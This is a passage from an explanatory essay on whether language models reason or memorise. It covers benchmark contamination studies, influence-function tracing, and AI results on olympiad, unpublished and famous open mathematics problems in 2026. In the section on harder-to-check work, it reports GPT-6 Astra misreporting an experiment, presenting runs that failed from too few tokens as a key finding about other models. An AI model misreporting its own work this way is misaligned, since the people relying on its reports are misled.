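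A model may also have seen the test problems or their answers in its training data, which is called contamination. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect using 1,205 new questions, written by people in the style of the public GSM8K test. A model may still recognise a question if only its names and numbers are changed, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did, and writing new questions avoids this weakness.

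To make the new set, GSM1k, as hard as the old one, GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old questions and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old questions or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets, although such early models could solve few of the questions.

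The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new questions. Most versions of Phi and Mistral did worse on them, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. For a model that scores about 80%, chance alone could produce a gap of around 3 points, so the consistent drops within a family are better evidence than any single model's result.

The gap allows a rough estimate of what share of the old test's answers a model has memorised. Suppose it has memorised a share *m* of them and solves the other old questions as well as it solves new ones, with accuracy *b*. Its score on the old test is then *a* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*b*, which gives *m* = (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). The table applies this formula to two imaginary models.

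| Old test | New test | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 50% | 12% |
| 97% | 95% | 40% |

The first model resembles Phi-2, which dropped 6 points but still solved over half of the new questions, so most of its right answers can't have depended on memory. The second shows that a strong model can memorise much of a test with little effect on its score, because it could have solved most of those questions anyway. A small gap therefore shows that memorisation added little to a model's score, but the model may still have seen the test.

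Contamination doesn't fully explain the drops either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was weak, and one of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained on similar questions, or picked the version of a model that scored best on GSM8K.

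*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the numbers in GSM8K questions and also found uneven results. The gap between scores on the original and changed questions was 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, but only about 1 for GPT-4o. Phi-3 Mini did slightly better on the changed questions, even though scores in its family dropped on GSM1k.

### Models that recite the test

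Some models can write out test questions from memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems on a newer test.

Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. It could have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it, so this doesn't show that it had memorised the answers.

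Several reinforcement learning studies had reported that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when the training rewarded answers at random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this, but much of the improvement only brought the model up to the score it already got without its usual chat format. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards reliably improved the model's performance, but random rewards did not. Gains on an old public test are therefore weak evidence that training has taught a model to reason better.

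The problem persists in newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Each model was given a few solved examples and a test question, then made to keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80.1% of the GSM8K test questions with their answers, although none of these were in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 0.8%.

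When the researchers marked every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91% to 17%. This marking capped the score at about 20%, so the 17% isn't an estimate of how well ERNIE would do without memorisation. ERNIE got about 86% of the unrecited questions right, compared with 92% of the recited ones. It may have seen the unrecited questions in training too, so only a test on new questions could show how well it does without having seen them.

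*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also compared models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on modified versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 76% to 63%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 84% to 68%. These drops suggest the models had adapted to the original tasks, but the modifications may also have made the tasks harder. GSM1k's checks with people and older models were meant to rule out a difference in difficulty between its problems and the originals.

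Training a model on a test doesn't guarantee a high score on it. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53% on six tests after training on the complete tests three times, along with 10,000 other examples. It averaged 42% after training on 15,000 examples that didn't include the tests, and 61% after training on 1.2 million such examples, so more training on other problems helped more than training on the tests.

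### Practice on the same kind of question

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes training on the test questions themselves from training on many similar ones. A model that has seen three questions in the style of GSM8K may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may be able to complete a familiar pattern. A new set such as GSM1k can't show which of these a model is doing, because practice on similar questions would raise scores on both the old and new sets.

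Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", differently worded examples that would teach a model how to solve a particular test question. For example, one question in the programming test MBPP asks for a function that flattens a list containing other lists, and the training data included another function that does the same thing. The researchers found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76% of a harder set from CodeForces. The filters developers normally use to remove test questions caught very few of these duplicates.

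Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of stories that require several steps of inference. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and rose as much on the other half of the questions, but not on a separate set of detective stories. They call this shallow generalization, because the model had learned something useful for the whole test but not for a related one. However, the model scored close to chance on the detective stories before and after training, so they may have been too hard to reveal an improvement.

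When a smaller share of the training examples (5%) were duplicates, each of three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than after uncontaminated training. For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from the uncontaminated version getting worse during training. Duplicates of MBPP questions raised accuracy on another programming test from 55% to 67%, while duplicates of logic puzzles helped little or did harm.

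These experiments are better evidence of cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers chose what to add to the training data. But they don't show what the models learned. Training on one kind of problem can teach a model a shortcut that works only for that kind, or a correct method that it doesn't apply elsewhere. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against treating their results as a debunking of language models' abilities.

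How much contamination matters may also depend on how a model answers. On a tax-law test, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) found that models with more estimated contamination were usually more accurate when they answered directly, but the link was weak when their answers went through Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Answering directly, Gemini 3 Pro, at about 90% estimated contamination, scored 95%, and GPT-4.1, at about 30%, scored 86%. The more contaminated models also tended to be newer, so they might have done better anyway.

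### Tracing answers to documents

Frequency counts show which words were common in training, but not which documents affected a particular answer. The direct way to find out would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how the answer changed. Since this is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, researchers estimate the result with an influence function:

influence = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*

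Here *L* is the model's prediction error on the document, and *f* is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer. ∇ is the direction of weight change that raises each quantity fastest. Training on the document lowers *L*, hence the minus sign. *H* measures how much changing the weights in each direction would raise the error on the training data as a whole. A document has a large positive influence if it pushes the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely and raises this overall error only slightly.

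Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. One factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line and solving simple equations.

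For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the answer almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. The most influential documents for slope questions often explained the formula or contained code that calculated the slope.

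Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to slope questions with different numbers. Answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, which suggests that the models drew on many documents at once when reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models used procedures learned from worked examples and explanations, rather than retrieving stored answers.

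This is good evidence against the memoriser, but it can't distinguish the neighbour-checker from the careless adder. Either could have learned a procedure, even a wrong one, from many examples of addition without having seen the answer to a particular sum.

The method has other limits. The 5 million documents contain 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of what such models learn from, so the sample could have missed an influential document containing the answer. The calculation treats the network's layers as independent and ignores the weights that control attention. As a check, Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained the model, and its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. They also chose problem types that the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the findings may not apply to harder problems or to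 wrong answers.

### What a link with frequency can show

A link between frequency and accuracy can have several causes. Common problems may be easier, as with multiplying by 10, and things that appear often in training also tend to be well known. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) could separate training frequency from popularity because the training data was public. When models were asked how popular people, places and products were, their answers matched how often each had appeared in training more closely than how often people looked it up on Wikipedia.

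Even with difficulty held equal, a general method may run less reliably on rare material. Suppose the careless adder gets 3% of columns wrong with familiar numbers and 6% with unfamiliar ones:

| Length of sum | Familiar numbers | Unfamiliar numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 digits | 91% | 83% |
| 20 digits | 54% | 29% |

The adder uses long addition in both cases, but someone who saw only the 20-digit scores might think it had a method for familiar numbers and mostly guessed at the rest. Error rates per step are fairer to compare, and the kind of mistake also helps show whether the model has a method. A few wrong letters in a decoded sentence suggest an unreliable method, while a line from *Hamlet* instead of the decoded text suggests that the model had no working method for that cipher.

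People are also more accurate with familiar material. Most would make more mistakes sorting a list in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order, but we don't usually conclude that they can't sort. Still, a method that fails twice as often on unfamiliar numbers is less robust than one that doesn't, even if every step it prescribes is correct.

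## New problems with no published solution

Neither contamination nor memorised answers can explain an AI proof of a conjecture that had been open for decades, because nobody had written the proof down. But every step in the solution to a new problem can be familiar. For example, probably nobody has ever added a given pair of random 40-digit numbers before, but the sum needs only a table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. A model that solves a new problem has at least combined known methods in a way it hadn't seen, and it may also have invented a new method.

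### Contests and unpublished problems

The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad set new problems every year, so the problems can't be in the training data of a model trained before the contest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts how several models solved five of the six problems in July 2025, which shocked mathematicians. But contestants prepare by practising standard techniques on old problems, and the setters already know that each problem has a fairly short solution.

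First Proof, a project started by 11 mathematicians, tests models on unpublished research problems. In February 2026, the mathematicians posted ten problems and gave everyone a week to solve them. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026), OpenAI thought at least five of its models' answers were probably right. The Harvard Mathematics Department says language models collectively solved six or more. Some solutions were almost impossible to vet, and the organisers couldn't always tell how much mathematicians had helped the models.

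For the second round, the organisers ran the models themselves, and the models received no human help. Ten researchers each supplied a question they had answered but not yet published, and 30 mathematicians vetted the models' answers, Nature reports. The graders accepted a proof if its flaws were small enough for a journal to ask only for minor revisions. A few answers were borderline, so the scores are ranges. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems. The best of the four systems, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but let it consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck.

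Together, the four systems also solved only six or seven problems, so the other three added at most one to the winner's total. The systems mostly failed on the same few problems, which random mistakes wouldn't explain. With only ten problems, though, the council's lead of about two could be luck.

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a larger set of mostly unpublished problems whose answers a program can check. Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026, found that models had reached 94% by September. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier. Because the program checks only the final answer, a model can get credit for an argument with gaps. Epoch AI disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see many of its problems and solutions, though OpenAI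 had agreed not to train on them.

ARC-AGI-3 tests models on short games that require no advanced mathematics. The model gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. A score of 100% means finishing every game as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. According to MindStudio, an adapter preserved the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models on OpenAI's chart ran under less favourable conditions, so part of the improvement may come from the set-up. The ARC Prize team, which created the benchmark, called the result a step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. Testing on new games also doesn't rule out that developers may have trained their models on many similar ones.

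### Open problems

With an open problem, even the developer can't have the solution in advance. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known ones:

| Date | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September | Navier–Stokes, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | OpenAI solved it |
| October | Unique games conjecture, about how closely a computer can approximate the answers to some hard problems | OpenAI proved it |
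| October | Exponential-time hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem takes exponentially long to solve | OpenAI refuted it |
| November | Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are spread out | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude models |
| November | VP ≠ VNP, about which formulas are hard to compute | Anthropic and OpenAI each proved it |
| November | How fast the work of multiplying two large matrices must grow with their size | OpenAI found the exact rate |

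People had already done groundwork for some of these results. Hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tristan Buckmaster posted related work he had done with Alpöge. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

The unique games proof was part of an October 6 release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote that the results, if they held up, were more progress in theoretical computer science than the previous three decades had brought. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

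The results also cover a wide range of mathematics. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was similar, at 78 of 372. This share matters because a computer can refute a claim about all whole numbers by trying candidates until it finds one exception, while proving the claim requires an argument that covers infinitely many cases.

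### VP ≠ VNP

One of these results shows more closely what the models did. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger table, both use every product that takes one number from each row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant subtracts half of them.

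With 20 rows there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A method taught in university courses finds the determinant without calculating them all, and for *n* rows it takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³. The fastest known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps.

In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such method exists if a computer may only add and multiply. An algebraic circuit starts with the numbers in the table and some constants, then repeatedly adds or multiplies two results it already has. Its size is the number of operations. VP is the class of formulas (strictly, families of polynomials whose degree doesn't grow too fast) that can be computed by circuits whose size is bounded by a fixed power of *n*. A formula in VNP is made by taking a formula in VP with some extra variables and adding up its values for every way of setting those variables to 0 or 1. Each extra variable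 doubles the number of terms. Valiant proved that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, so VP and VNP differ exactly if the permanent has no circuits that small.

Anthropic's paper proves that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that a circuit for the permanent needs size at least 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)^(4/3), for some constant *c*. With base-2 logarithms, this equals *n* to the power *c*∛(log *n*). The cube root grows without limit, so the size eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. But it grows very slowly, reaching 3 when *n* is about 134 million and 10 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. OpenAI's paper has a fourth root instead. Both lower bounds are far below 2ⁿ, so the true difficulty of the permanent is still unknown.

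The proof divides into two cases, using a variant of a tool that Volker Strassen developed. One case uses rank, which measures how many rows of a table are independent of each other. The other uses diagonalization, which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Georg Cantor did this in the nineteenth century with a list of endless digit sequences, by changing the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on. The changed digits form a new sequence that isn't on the list.

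*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the proof into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, regardless of how persuasive the text is or who wrote it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, considers this a much higher standard than journals normally apply.

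But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. The website Left to Solve invites people to point AI agents at 45,232 open problems, and Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) reports that many of the machine-accepted submissions answered the wrong question. For a famous conjecture, experts can check the meaning by reading the formal statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof.

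### How new the ideas are

Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", and Fortnow published a survey of it in 2000. Neither company's proof uses geometric complexity theory, a programme that mathematicians developed largely to separate the permanent from the determinant. Tom Gur of Cambridge University nevertheless told *New Scientist* that the result went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, according to a Chinese report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. These judgements can both be right if the proofs combine old techniques in a new way.

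Experts describe other results in similar terms. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognises one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". OpenAI's October release also included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and according to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Howlett reports that the models in First Proof were especially good at finding obscure references and trying well-known techniques in new places. One model succeeded with a strategy that the people who set the problem had thought of but found too tedious.

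Some answers, however, contradicted what experts expected. The work needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to some power. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he often heard colleagues say with extreme confidence that this power was 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. William Gasarch had suspected in October that 9/4 might be the best possible, but he admits in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he never considered that anyone might prove it.

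The exponential-time hypothesis is a similar case. Researchers had assumed it for years to derive other results. McCoy and colleagues found that language models lean towards answers that are likely as text, and a model that relied on this tendency would have tried to prove the hypothesis rather than refute it. People could still understand the refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler versions.

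### What a checker adds

A published proof shows that a model found a right argument at least once, but not how many wrong ones came first. The careless adder gets only about 5% of 100-digit sums right, but 100 attempts would include a right answer 99% of the time, and someone who could recognise it could pick it out. This works even when a majority vote would fail because the right answer isn't the most common one. The neighbour-checker gains nothing from repeated attempts, since it makes the same mistake each time. Checking answers can therefore turn a noisy procedure into a reliable system, but it can't help a shortcut that never gives the right answer.

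Checking finished proofs also can't make up for poor judgment about what to try. Suppose a proof requires 100 decisions. If a model chooses well 95% of the time, about one attempt in 170 will succeed, and a checker makes such a model very useful. If it chooses well half the time, it will need about 10³⁰ attempts. If it could find out after each decision whether it had chosen well, it would need only about 200 choices in total. But Lean can confirm only that a step is valid, and most valid steps don't help prove the theorem, so the model has to judge for itself which ones are promising.

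OpenAI says a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues put the average cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, which they say rules out a swarm of thousands of agents. A single agent can still try and abandon many approaches on that budget. Only ten of the results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders can't tell how much searching the others took.

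### The problems that models didn't solve

OpenAI's model solved or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, which isn't low for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. A second run would help show how the model works. If every problem had a 9% chance of success on each run, the model would solve a mostly different set the second time, with only about 35 of the original 372 among them. That would suggest a noisy procedure that can solve almost any of the problems. Solving nearly the same set again would instead suggest a fixed limit, with some problems within the model's reach and others beyond it. One could then check whether the unsolved problems needed techniques that are rare in the literature.

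Most announcements don't give the number of attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results that had cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1–5%. The writer also noted that AI systems had solved three of the 50 open problems on Epoch AI's public list, mostly less interesting ones.

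Open problems also can't be used for most of the tests described earlier, because their answers are unknown and they don't come in equally hard versions. Nezhurina and colleagues knew the answers to their question about Alice's brother, so they could ask it in four versions, 60 times each.

### Work that is harder to check

Few kinds of work have an equivalent of Lean, the automatic proof checker. Epoch AI graded models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

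The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This limits the value of search, because producing more attempts doesn't help a model that can't tell which is best. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a project from the October round that was spoiled by a missing check. GPT-6 Astra, which shared the top score by meeting 65% of the grading criteria, ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

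Models can fall short on new problems even when their answers can be checked. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. Success was easy to measure because a better technique produces a better-trained model. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This may partly be because each experiment is slow and expensive, so a model gets far fewer tries than it does with a proof. The result also covers only one technique, which is a small sample.

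The Epoch tasks also differ from mathematics because they depend on the organisation's habits and preferences, which staff know but a model has to infer from a few examples. Failing to match a house style for charts is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning, weaker than misreading an experiment.

### General reasoning, or wide training and search?

The best argument for general reasoning starts from the length of the proofs. A proof with thousands of steps fails if one essential step is wrong, and there are too many possible proofs to search blindly. Yet the models found general arguments in many fields, mostly with fairly modest computing, and some of these arguments contradicted common opinion. It is hard to see how a collection of shortcuts could do this, because shortcuts fail on unusual cases, and mathematicians often leave a problem open because the usual approaches fail on it.

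The best argument for the other side is that models' training suits mathematics better than any other subject. Their data probably includes most published mathematics, and reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check. A system that has learned every published technique, can keep trying and can test its own work might find many combinations that specialists had missed, without being able to reason equally well in other subjects. This would explain why most of the ingredients are familiar, why more than 90% of the attempts failed, and why models did so much worse at Epoch AI's research tasks. It would also explain why GPT-6.2 Astra can still fail some of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

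The two arguments are partly about different abilities. Lean rejects invalid steps however familiar their wording, so the proofs are strong evidence that models can draw valid conclusions on unfamiliar problems, at least when they can discard their mistakes. The proofs are much weaker evidence about where the ideas come from. A model's choice of approach could depend heavily on what worked in similar published problems, even if it then carries out the approach correctly.

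P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, may provide a harder test. Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that nobody has a good approach to it, and compares using language models on it to sending cavemen to the moon. A reader replied that people might once have said the same about the best way to stack spheres, which mathematicians settled with techniques that didn't exist when the problem was posed. Aaronson, by contrast, now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". If Fortnow is right and a model finds a proof anyway, it will be hard to call the proof a recombination of known techniques. If models keep failing, that will show much less, because every mathematician who has tried has failed too.
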